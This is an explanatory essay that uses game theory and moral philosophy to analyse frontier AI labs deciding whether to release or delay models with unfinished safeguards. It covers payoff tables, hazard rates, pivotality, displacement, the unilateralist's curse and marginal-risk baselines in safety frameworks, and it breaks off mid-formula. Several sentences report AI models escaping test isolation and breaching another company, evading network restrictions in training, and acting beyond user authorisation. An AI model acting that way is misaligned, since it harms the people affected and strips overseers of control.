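# Choosing between two imperfect safety options when AI developers compete

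## The choice and the tools for analysing it

AI developers sometimes have to choose between two options that both leave a serious risk. Here, a lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the frontier, which is the capability of the most capable model any lab has at the time. Suppose a lab has a new model that finds and exploits holes in software better than anything on sale, but the model's safeguards are unfinished. The filters meant to block requests for help with attacks still let some through, and in tests the model sometimes does things its user never authorised. The lab can release the model now or hold it back for three months to finish the safeguards. A rival has a similar model and may release it at any time.

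Releasing the model now would give anyone with an account, including criminals, access to a model with weak filters. Delay has its own dangers. The rival may ship in the meantime, perhaps with worse filters, and take the customers whose fees pay for the lab's safety work. Firms that would have used the model to fix their own software have to wait. A model can also cause harm before it is released. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in the summer of 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. Ship and Delay are both imperfect options, meaning that each leaves a serious risk or has a serious drawback, and nothing better is available.

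The case resembles real events. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Two months later, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models, and its chief executive wrote of "costly delays" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

A regulator faces a version of the same problem when the only rule that can pass has gaps. Labs will go on doing whatever the rule leaves out, but waiting for a better one leaves them unregulated in the meantime. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, though voluntary, has a gap of this kind. It provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, as Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

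### The choice as a game

The lab's problem is hard because of the rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains why with a traveller who has to pick a bridge. If falling rocks kill one in ten travellers on one bridge, she can weigh that 10 percent risk against a day's walk to a safer bridge, because the rocks fall at the same rate whatever she plans. If a gunman is waiting on the far bank, he tries to guess which bridge she will take while she tries to guess where he will wait. The lab faces both kinds of problem. It can test how well its filters hold, roughly as the traveller can count rocks, but whether the rival releases depends partly on what the rival expects the lab to do.

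Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as consisting of players, strategies and payoffs. The players here are two labs, A and B. A strategy is a player's plan for every point at which it must choose. Each lab chooses once, without first seeing the other's choice, so it has only two strategies, Ship and Delay. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome, and it depends on what both players do.

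In this example, the market for the new models is worth 100 units over the coming year. If both labs ship, or both delay, they split it equally. If only one ships, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. A disaster during that year could destroy both businesses and reduce both payoffs to zero. Its probability is 5 percent if both labs delay, 10 percent if one ships and 15 percent if both ship. These figures are chosen for easy arithmetic and don't describe a real market. Some risk remains even if both labs delay, because older models stay in use and the labs still run the new ones internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes the same feature in its model, where capabilities that have run ahead of safety continue to produce risk even while both firms pause.

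To compare strategies one needs expected payoffs. An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, with each one weighted by its probability. If both labs delay, lab A gets 50 with probability 95 percent and nothing with probability 5 percent:

0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 0 = 47.5

Lab B gets the same. If only one lab ships, it expects 0.90 × 80 = 72 and the other expects 0.90 × 20 = 18. If both ship, each expects 0.85 × 50 = 42.5.

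| | B delays | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A 47.5, B 47.5 | A 18, B 72 |
| **A ships** | A 72, B 18 | A 42.5, B 42.5 |

A player's best response is the option that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B delays, A gets 72 by shipping and 47.5 by delaying, so Ship is A's best response. If B ships, A gets 42.5 by shipping and 18 by delaying, so Ship is again A's best response. A strategy is dominant if it does better than every alternative whatever the other players do. With these numbers, Ship is dominant for both labs.

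A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Both labs shipping is a Nash equilibrium because a lab that switched to Delay alone would drop from 42.5 to 18. If both labs delayed, either could go from 47.5 to 72 by shipping, so that is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. Here, both labs end up shipping even though each would get more if both delayed.

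Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", the usual name for this pattern. Different figures in the same table would give other games, such as the stag hunt and chicken. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) links the stag hunt to the adoption of safe practices and chicken to brinkmanship. When a game has more than one equilibrium, the concept of equilibrium predicts much less, because something outside the table has to explain why the players all expect the same one.

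The set-up simplifies by treating each lab as a single player that can rank outcomes, work out which actions lead to them and choose the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article allows a firm to count as such a player, but a real lab has researchers and investors who may want different things. The expected payoffs also assume that a lab is indifferent between a certain 47.5 and a 95 percent chance of 50, but a board that fears bankruptcy might well prefer the certain 47.5.

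The choice between Ship and Delay also omits a third option, which is to give defenders early access. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyses a lab that can give its model to defenders before releasing it to the public. Early access remains the lab's equilibrium choice across the range of capability estimates supplied by the paper's panel of language models. It also makes attacks less frequent, because defenders' protection in this analysis comes from their capability lead over attackers, and giving both sides the same model creates no such lead. A lab that can offer early access has a better option than Ship or Delay, at least for a model whose main danger is misuse by hackers. Early access would help less with a model that exceeds its instructions, since the defenders' copy would do that too.

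The results of the Ship/Delay game also depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster hits both labs, so that each lab risks its rival's payoff as well as its own. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), by contrast, a company risks only its own payoff. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development over repeated rounds, and the winner of the race then faces a random draw. If the draw goes badly, the winner loses its prize and everything it has earned, while the rival keeps its own earnings.

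### From a hazard to a probability

The 5, 10 and 15 percent above are probabilities for a whole year. Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh, start instead from a hazard, which is the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet, a condition people tend to forget.

Say the hazard is 1 percent a month. Over a year that seems to make 12 percent, but the second month's 1 percent applies only to the cases that survived the first. Of 100 cases, 99 get through one month, 98.01 get through two and about 88.6 get through twelve, which leaves a probability of disaster of 11.4 percent. This calculation pretends that the danger strikes once at the end of each month. A hazard acts all the time, and the exact formula for that is

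P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718 and H is the cumulative hazard, the monthly hazards added up. Here H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P comes to 11.3 percent. Gan uses this same example and rounds it to 11.

The correction hardly matters for small risks but does for large ones. In Gan's illustrative case of development at full speed, the cumulative hazard is about 1.39, which is above one and so can't be a probability. The formula converts it to a probability of 75 percent. Halving the hazard lowers that probability to 50 percent, not 37.5 percent. Saying that a measure "halves the risk" is therefore ambiguous unless we know whether it halves the hazard or the probability.

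The formula can also convert a yearly probability into a monthly hazard. A 5 percent chance of disaster over a year corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.43 percent a month, 10 percent to 0.88 percent, and 15 percent to 1.35 percent. Each lab that ships therefore adds a little under half a percentage point a month.

Hazards can change over time, and delaying a release only makes sense if they do. Suppose a release with unfinished filters carries a hazard of 2 percent a month for the three months the lab needs to finish them, and 0.5 percent a month for the next nine. The cumulative hazard over the year is 0.06 + 0.045 = 0.105, which gives a probability of about 10 percent, and more than half of it comes from the first three months. A lab that delays is trying to avoid those three months of higher hazard. Delay reduces the risk to the extent that the hazard during the delay, while the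 model is unreleased and the rival is free to act, is below 2 percent a month.

### Better for the lab, for the world, or as a rule for everyone

People who argue about such a decision often conflate three questions: which option is better for the lab, which is better for the world given what the rival does, and which would be better if every lab chose it. In the Ship/Delay game, each question can be analysed separately, and the answers sometimes differ.

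Lab A does better by shipping, whatever B does. Shipping gains it 24.5 if B delays (72 instead of 47.5) and, by coincidence, the same amount if B ships (42.5 instead of 18).

The calculation for the world includes B's payoff as well as A's. If B delays and A switches from Delay to Ship, A gains 24.5 and B loses 29.5, so the two labs together lose 5. Most of A's gain is business taken from B, which cancels out in the total. The net loss of 5 comes from five extra percentage points of disaster risk on a market of 100. A bears 4 of that loss because it now has 80% of the market, and B bears 1.

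A disaster would also harm people outside the industry. If they would lose 1,000, five extra percentage points of risk give them an expected loss of 50. An externality is a loss that falls on someone other than the person who decides. A lab's hazard externality is the part of the risk it creates that falls on others and that it does not count. Here that is 51 of the total expected loss of 55. The published models are narrower. In Gan's model, the labs share the hazard only among themselves, so each of three equal labs counts a third of what its own speed adds. Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms in their model count only their own lost profits, and that firms which cared about society's losses would find it easier to hold back.

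Shipping has benefits for outsiders too. Suppose customers gain 30 from having one of the new models three months early. If A alone releases, then in expectation the labs together lose 5, the public loses 50 and customers gain 30, a net loss of 25. If a disaster would do only 200 of damage to the public, the public's expected loss falls to 10 and the release becomes a net gain of 15. A's own gain is 24.5 in both cases because it leaves out the damage to others, which largely determines whether the world gains or loses. Calculating the net result also requires adding up gains and losses across different people, and standard game theory offers no way of doing that; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that one player's payoffs are not comparable with another's. The weights have to come from somewhere else, and people will disagree about them.

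The question about everyone compares the cell of the table where both labs ship with the one where both delay. Each lab expects 42.5 if both ship and 47.5 if both delay, so the labs themselves would prefer a rule that made both wait. The total effect on the world can differ from that of a single release. Suppose the disaster is again the smaller one, in which the public loses 200, and a second model adds nothing for customers who already have the first. If both labs ship instead of delaying, the labs lose 10 between them, the public loses 20 and customers gain 30. The net effect is zero, whereas a single early release had a net benefit.

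Gan's "common rule" addresses this last question only for the industry. It sets the same share of computing power for research at every lab, chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff. Gan states that this differs from the best outcome for society, because the calculation leaves out benefits to customers and losses to outsiders.

The labs prefer joint delay in the Ship/Delay game partly because the market is fixed at 100. If shipping early adds no money to the market, any extra risk makes joint delay better for them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which speed does bring in money. Leaving disasters aside, two companies that always develop safely earn 59 for every 68 that two unsafe ones earn. Joint safety is better for them only once the maximum risk of a disaster passes about 13 percent. Similarly, if two early releases made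 the Ship/Delay market 12 percent larger, each lab would expect 0.85 × 56 = 47.6, slightly more than it gets when both delay, and the labs would no longer have any reason to want the rule.

People often use an argument that answers one of the three questions as if it answered another. "The rival will release anyway" is relevant to what one lab should do, but it is not an objection to a rule that stops the rival too. "If every lab behaved like this, we would have a disaster" is a reason for such a rule, but it does not show that one lab does any good by waiting alone. CBS News reports the objection that restrictions on AI research could let China overtake the United States. This objection is about who counts as "everyone", because a rule that binds only American labs leaves other players free to release, and its effect depends on what they do.

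## When one actor's choice changes the outcome

It may or may not matter that the rival will release anyway, depending on whether the lab is pivotal. An actor is pivotal if its choice changes the outcome, given what the others do. A voter is pivotal when the other votes are tied, but not when one candidate is a thousand votes ahead.

In the Ship/Delay game, each release adds five percentage points to the probability of disaster whatever the other lab does, so either lab can always lower the risk by delaying. With real risks, one lab's restraint can prevent a harm completely, make it a little less likely or have no effect, depending on how the risk arises. This is easiest to see if we hold the rivals' behaviour fixed, although real rivals may speed up or slow down when one lab holds back.

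### Three ways of producing risk

Some harms need only one release. Suppose several labs have a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and each is deciding whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy. Nobody can recall published weights, and a second set adds little to the first. If a lab has three rivals and each holds back with probability q, independently of the others, the lab's own restraint prevents the harm only when all three hold back. The probability of that is

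q × q × q = q³

If three rivals each hold back independently with probability q, the probability that all of them hold back is 0.73 at q = 0.9 and 0.125 at q = 0.5. This probability also falls as the number of rivals grows. With ten rivals at q = 0.9, it is only 0.35.

Labs probably don't decide independently, though, since they see much of the same evidence and deal with the same governments. If the three rivals always made the same choice, the probability that they all hold back would be q rather than q³, which for the less careful group is 0.5 instead of 0.125. A lab is therefore more likely to be pivotal when its rivals tend to make the same choice than when they decide independently.

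Some disasters can start separately at each lab, for example when a model escapes from an internal test. Suppose three labs each have an independent 10 percent chance of such a disaster. All three avoid it with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the risk of at least one disaster is 27.1 percent. If one lab stops, that risk falls to 19 percent. The drop is 8.1 percentage points rather than the full 10, because in some of the cases where that lab would have had a disaster, another lab would have had one too.

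When one actor's choice changes the outcome, the carelessness of others is a poor excuse for its own. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, describes a hypothetical biology lab that has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic and learns that a second lab is just as careless. If the two risks are independent, the combined risk is 1.99 percent a month, and the first lab still adds 0.99 percentage points of that.

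The overlap grows when the risks are large. A reader of the post gave an example in which each developer has an 80 percent chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and the first such system has only a 10 percent chance of being aligned well enough not to. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 72 percent. It rises to 86.4 percent with two and 89.28 percent with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points because the first two would very probably have caused a catastrophe already.

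The effect of one lab's choice also depends on whether the labs' risks are independent. If all three labs use the same training method, and that method has a 10 percent chance of a flaw that would cause a disaster at any lab using it, the total risk stays at 10 percent even if one lab stops. Risks can also make each other worse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) suggests that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies and become harder to control than any one of them alone. If so, stopping one lab would remove more than that lab's own risk.

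A third group of dangers depends on how capable the best model in the world is, and hardly at all on who built it. Suppose the leading lab's closest rival needs L months to reach the leader's present capability, and the leader pauses for D months. If both labs otherwise develop at the same pace, the pause delays the frontier by the smaller of D and L.

Take a lead of four months. After a two-month pause the rival is still two months short of the leader's old position, so the leader resumes in front and the whole frontier runs two months late. During a six-month pause the rival draws level after four months and carries on. The frontier runs four months late, and the last two months of the pause only put the former leader behind. If the labs are tied, a pause by one of them doesn't delay the frontier at all, and neither does a pause of any length by a lab that is already behind. (If the rival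 depends on copying the leader's results, a pause slows the rival too and the delay is longer.)

One developer's pause may delay the frontier only briefly, or not at all. After a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. On the simple formula, this delayed the frontier by 11 days if OpenAI led by at least that much, and by nothing if it was level with a rival. A delay reduces risk only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) justifies such pauses by the need for more time to meet safety standards.

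One model can pose all of these dangers, so whether stopping would make a difference has to be answered separately for each. A lab might be right that withholding its weights is pointless because equivalent weights are already on the internet, and still be fully responsible for the chance that its own next model escapes from a test.

### Displacement

Even a rival that changes none of its plans may gain customers when another lab holds back. Displacement, written d, is the share of a restrained lab's activity that rivals take over. Restraint removes the lab's own risk and adds back the rivals' risk on the share that moves to them, so it changes the total by

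d × (rival's risk) − (own risk)

where the rival's risk is what the whole activity would carry if the rival had all of it. A negative result means that restraint helps.

Suppose a lab's service carries a 2 percent risk of serious harm over a year, and the same service would carry a 5 percent risk if a rival provided it. Let d be the share of the service's use that would move to the rival if the lab held back. If d is 0.3, holding back changes the risk by 0.3 × 5 − 2 = −0.5 percentage points. If d is 0.5, it raises the risk by 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5 points. The risk stays the same when d is 0.4, the lab's own risk divided by the rival's.

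Restraint can therefore increase risk in this way only when the lab is safer than its rivals. If the rival's risk were also 2 percent, restraint would do no harm even if every customer moved. A lab that says it must stay in the market because the others are worse is making a claim about its relative safety as well as about customers, and it isn't a neutral judge of its own safety relative to rivals. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overestimate their own safety measures and underestimate those of competitors. Both errors make staying in the market easier to justify. Suppose the lab believes its risk is 2 percent and its rival's is 5 percent, when both are actually 3 percent. At d = 0.5, it expects restraint to add half a percentage point of risk, but restraint would actually remove 1.5 points.

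The formula treats risk as proportional to use. This works for harms such as bad health advice, which grow with the number of people who receive it. But in the virus example, one release does all the damage, so q³ is the better guide.

Nobody seems to have published a measured value of d for frontier models. When competition authorities review mergers, they estimate a very similar quantity called the diversion ratio, the share of one product's lost sales that goes to another product. The same methods could work here. When a lab has an outage, withdraws a model or delays one, its customers can switch to a rival, wait, use the lab's older models or give up. Usage records from companies that buy access to several labs' models would show how many did each. A short outage probably gives too low a figure, because moving a business to another model takes work that isn't worth doing for an afternoon.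 The long delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 should be more informative. A rival's spare computing power also limits d, since the rival can't take on customers it has no chips to serve.

Investigators would need to estimate d separately for attackers. Weakening one lab's safeguards to a competitor's level would leave the risk of misuse unchanged if attackers knew about the competitor's riskier model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues, who list these conditions, call the first two questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may well use the famous model instead of the most dangerous one. Investigators would have to record which models attackers used before and after a lab tightened its filters, because market shares would be a poor guide to this.

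### If I don't, someone else will

Philosophers discussed the general form of this argument long before there were AI labs. Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, treats "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments from the insignificance of what a single person does. He observes that most people aren't inclined to take it very seriously, but that it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences. For a lab, the argument could go like this:

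1. If this lab doesn't release a dangerous model, another lab will.
2. The outcome will then be no better than if this lab had released its own.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been.
4. So it isn't wrong for this lab to release the model.

Premise 1, "another lab will," is usually only probable. If each of three rivals independently has a 50% chance of doing so (q = 0.5), there is still a one in eight chance that none of them will. Premise 2 requires the substitute to be as harmful as the original and to arrive as soon. It fails when the risks are independent, because the lab's own disaster would add to any that other labs cause. It also fails for a frontier lab with a lead, because the substitute would arrive later. The premise is most plausible when a single release is enough to cause the harm and someone else is certain to make that release.

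In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) rejects premise 3. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman makes him worse off, because the other bullet would have killed him anyway. Premise 3 therefore implies that neither does wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. To exclude bystanders, he limits the set to the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Similarly, if two labs publish equivalent virus-making models on the same day, they together cause all of the resulting harm, even though each can truthfully claim that its own release made no difference.

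Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause fatal cancer. Each mine owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. In some jurisdictions each owner would still be liable, and the policy brief raises the possibility that AI companies could be liable on similar grounds.

Parfit's view gives a lab a reason not to take part in a harm, but the lab's restraint won't prevent the harm if the other lab is certain to publish. This reason will satisfy people who think it matters who does the harm, but not those who care only about how much harm occurs. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes, contains a related objection that Glover considers only whether an act makes a difference to others, whereas someone who objects to unfairness thinks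 it is bad even when it burdens nobody.

Glover's Principle of Divisibility addresses harms made up of many small contributions. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) lists its main example, the baked bean bandits. If a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates, no villager can notice any one bandit's theft, but all the plates end up empty. Under the principle, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager. The principle covers only harms that come in degrees, so it could apply to many labs each exposing users to slightly worse advice, but not to an all-or-nothing event such as the first publication of a dangerous model.

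For all-or-nothing events, the usual reply is to calculate the expected effect of one actor's choice. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives the example of a shopper buying one chicken from a butcher who orders them in batches of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for another batch, so the expected effect of a purchase is 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time. The same reasoning applies to the lab with three rivals at q = 0.5. If the harm would cost the public 1,000 units, a 12.5 percent chance of preventing it is worth 125, more than the entire market of 100 in the Ship/Delay game. The lab therefore has a very strong reason to hold back, even though doing so probably won't change the outcome.

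The philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that expected value reasoning works in general. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains that her doubts cover both cases where a person has an extremely small chance of making a difference and cases where a person can make only a very tiny one. In an earlier reply to Kagan, she also questioned whether every collective harm has a trigger point. If the line between harm and no harm is vague, there may be no single act that crosses it, and so no probability of crossing it to use in an expected value calculation.

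Budolfson (2018) objects in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that the 1/25 chance of making a difference is an average, and a shopper may know that their own chance is different. Supply chains contain buffers. If a shop always orders 1,000 chickens a week, sells about 700 and throws the rest away, it won't order fewer because one customer stops buying, so that customer's chance of making a difference is practically zero. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that such an argument, if it succeeds, usually applies to the whole group of customers who stop buying. Unless enough customers are likely to stop for the shop to change its order, the group's restraint is useless too.

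Nefsky's worry about tiny chances has less force for labs than for shoppers, because there are so few labs. *Marginal risk is BS* counts between three and ten frontier developers. Budolfson's point has more force, because labs watch each other closely. A lab that knows a rival has already published equivalent weights can't claim a q³ chance of preventing that harm, because its chance is now zero. Buffers exist here too. If an attacker can choose among five adequate models, removing one or two does nothing. A rule would then be pointless against that attacker if it covered only two of the five labs, but it might work if it covered all five.

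### The unilateralist's curse

So far the lab has expected others to release. If a lab instead finds that it is the only one that wants to release, it should worry about its own judgement.

Suppose five labs each have a model whose release would do more harm than good. Each lab wants what is best for the world and will release only if it judges that release is safe, but each has an independent 10 percent chance of judging wrongly. All five get it right with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so there is a 41 percent chance that at least one lab releases. When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts more often than it should, even if everyone has good motives. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares it to the winner's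 curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated what the item is worth. The example assumes no competitive pressure, which would presumably raise the 41 percent figure.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that discourages acting alone. One way to apply it is to require agreement. If three of the five labs had to judge a release safe, the probability of a mistaken release would fall from 41 percent to under 1 percent. Another way is for each lab to treat the others' verdicts as evidence. Suppose a release is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each lab's verdict is right 90 percent of the time. A lab that judges the release safe but learns that the other four judged it unsafe should put the odds at 729 to 1 that it is unsafe.

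These figures assume that the labs make errors independently. If all five labs rely on the same test, they all make the same mistake, and the chance of a bad release is 10 percent. The shared test also makes their agreement less informative. In a real market, a lab's failure to release is weak evidence that it thinks release is dangerous, since it may have run short of chips.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without society's consent often do good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The objection is fair, and a principle of this kind can go too far. If a beneficial release needed the agreement of all five labs, and each lab independently had a 10 percent chance of misjudging it, the release would be blocked 41 percent of the time. A majority rule limits both kinds of error here, but only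 because wrongly releasing and wrongly holding back are equally likely. It makes sense to require more agreement when a mistaken release can't be undone but a mistaken delay can.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Labs use a version of the replaceability argument in their safety policies, usually under the name marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk that a model or activity creates, and marginal risk is what it adds to the risk that would exist without it. If three independent labs each carry a 10 percent risk, the absolute risk from all three is 27.1 percent, and each lab's marginal risk, given the other two, is 8.1 percentage points. If two labs have published the same dangerous weights, each lab's marginal risk is zero however large the harm, so a low marginal risk doesn't show that the absolute risk is low.

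Marginal risk, the risk a new model adds relative to a baseline, is still a useful measure, and it is the right one for a lab asking what its own restraint would achieve. Williams and colleagues add that catastrophes are rare, so their absolute probabilities are hard to estimate, while comparing two models is often feasible. Choosing the baseline is difficult. They list four that people use for frontier AI: human performance, the state of the world at some past date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

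The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk without any use of language models as its baseline, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. Loss of control can't happen without AI, so the marginal risk is the whole risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as 2023-level technology, from baselines that include the most risk-enabling models already available. It reports that developers are inconsistent in specifying which type they use, and warns that with the second type, each model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

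Suppose the risk of some catastrophe was 1 percent in 2023, and a lab may release a model if it adds no more than one percentage point. The first new model raises the risk to 2 percent and passes. The second raises it to 3 percent, so it fails if measured from 2023 but passes if measured from the first model. If each model is measured from the previous one, ten such releases bring the risk to 11 percent, all within the rule, and nothing in the rule brings it back down.

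A rule that allows a percentage increase in risk is worse in the long run. If each model may be 20 percent riskier than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by about six. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth and says that developers who publish their models' weights, in particular, should not justify a release by comparing it with their own previous one.

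Labs can also pass the test by taking smaller steps. A model that adds three points of risk fails a one-point limit, but three successive models that each add one point all pass. *Marginal risk is BS* observes that a lab can do this without slowing down. Increases also add up across labs, so if ten companies each add 1 percent in a month, the total risk rises by about 10 percent.

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The clause in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* is among the more careful. It allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that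 overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy had a similar provision.

The last of OpenAI's conditions slows the decline in safety standards but doesn't stop it. If every other lab stays only slightly safer than the least careful one, that lab sets the standard for the industry, and a lab that has made no such promise can lower it again at any time. The other conditions are hard to verify because a lab would need to know how capable a competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work, and labs often struggle to establish either for their own models. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

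Google DeepMind's framework also allows comparison with competitors, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowers its score for that. The same assessment gives every company less than 25 percent for defining how much risk it will tolerate in terms that outsiders can check. Without a stated limit on total risk, nothing prevents a series of small increases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard process in which an organisation decides what risk is acceptable before it evaluates the risks it has found. If a lab measures itself against competitors, their next release can change what it counts as acceptable.

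A relative standard can prevent each new system from being a little more dangerous than the one before. European transport regulation has a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues mention it as an example of marginal risk in another industry. Total risk can still grow under this rule if the number of systems keeps increasing.

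The obvious alternative is to keep the baseline fixed. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents static historical standards and marginal risk as the two approaches developers choose between. A fixed standard keeps the accepted level of risk from rising at any lab that follows it, but that lab may lose customers to a rival whose product already poses the danger the lab is trying to prevent. A limit on the total risk from all labs would avoid this, but someone would have to divide it up. If the limit allows five more points of risk and ten labs each want to add one, five labs will have to wait, and no lab's own safety policy can determine which five.

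## Which game the labs are playing

In the Ship/Delay game, Ship is a lab's best response whatever its rival does. That result depends on the disaster probabilities. Each lab gets 50 from the market if both make the same choice. If only one ships, it gets 80 and its rival gets 20. With these market values fixed, three sets of disaster probabilities produce three different games.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
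|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if both delay, one ships, both ship | 5%, 15%, 20% | 5%, 45%, 60% | 5%, 30%, 80% |
| Each lab's payoff if both delay | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Payoff of a lab that ships alone | 68 | 44 | 56 |
| Payoff of a lab that delays alone | 17 | 11 | 14 |
| Each lab's payoff if both ship | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Best response to Delay | Ship | Delay | Ship |
| Best response to Ship | Ship | Ship | Delay |

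### One market, three games

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent. In the first column of the table, Ship is likewise a lab's best choice whatever its rival does, so a rival's promise to wait doesn't give the lab a reason to wait too. That would change if a single release were much riskier. A lab that ships alone expects 80 × (1 − risk), which falls below the 47.5 it expects when both wait once the risk passes about 41 percent.

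A smaller commercial advantage would also turn the game into a stag hunt, even if the models were no more dangerous. Suppose customers are slow to switch, so a lab shipping alone gets 55 of the market instead of 80. At a 15 percent risk, it expects 0.85 × 55 = 46.75, so it does slightly better by delaying if its rival delays too.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each player's best response is to copy the other, so both labs delaying is an equilibrium, and so is both labs shipping. Each lab much prefers that both delay (47.5 against 20), but a lab that delays while its rival ships gets only 11. With the figures in the table, delaying is better only if a lab is more than 72 percent sure its rival will delay too. Better information about the rival's plans can therefore change the decision, unlike in a prisoner's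 dilemma.

Chicken is the game of two drivers heading straight at each other, where each wants the other to swerve. The best response is the opposite of what the rival does. If the rival is certain to ship, the lab should delay, because delaying is worth 14 to it and shipping only 10. The fact that the rival will release anyway is then a selfish reason to hold back. But each lab prefers to be the one that ships, and may try to look as if it can't be stopped. If neither convinces the other, the equilibrium is for each to ship with 68 percent probability. Both then ship 46 percent of the time, and the average risk of disaster is about 51 percent, far above the 30 percent from a single release. The game is Chicken only if the second release is very dangerous. If the risk with both models out were below 72 percent instead of 80, shipping would again be the best response whatever the rival did.

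The risks have to be as high as 45 or 80 percent in a year because the labs in this example count only their own lost sales. Suppose each lab also counts a loss K from a disaster, perhaps because it expects lawsuits or cares about the public. With risks of 5, 15 and 20 percent, breaking a joint delay gains a lab 20.5 in expected sales but adds ten percentage points of risk, so a lab prefers to keep the delay if K is above 205. Shipping when the rival ships gains 23 and adds only five points, so a lab prefers to ship if K is below 460. Between those values the labs are in a stag hunt, and above 460 Delay is dominant. If a disaster would cost the public 1,000, labs that counted a third of that would be in a stag hunt, while labs that counted only their own lost sales would be in a prisoner's dilemma at the same risks.

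### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

Many people who write about the AI race assume it is a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, formally models the race as one. The players are two countries, such as the United States and China, and the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks.

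Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline speed and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI. That country receives A and the other receives B. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the danger of a catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

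(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

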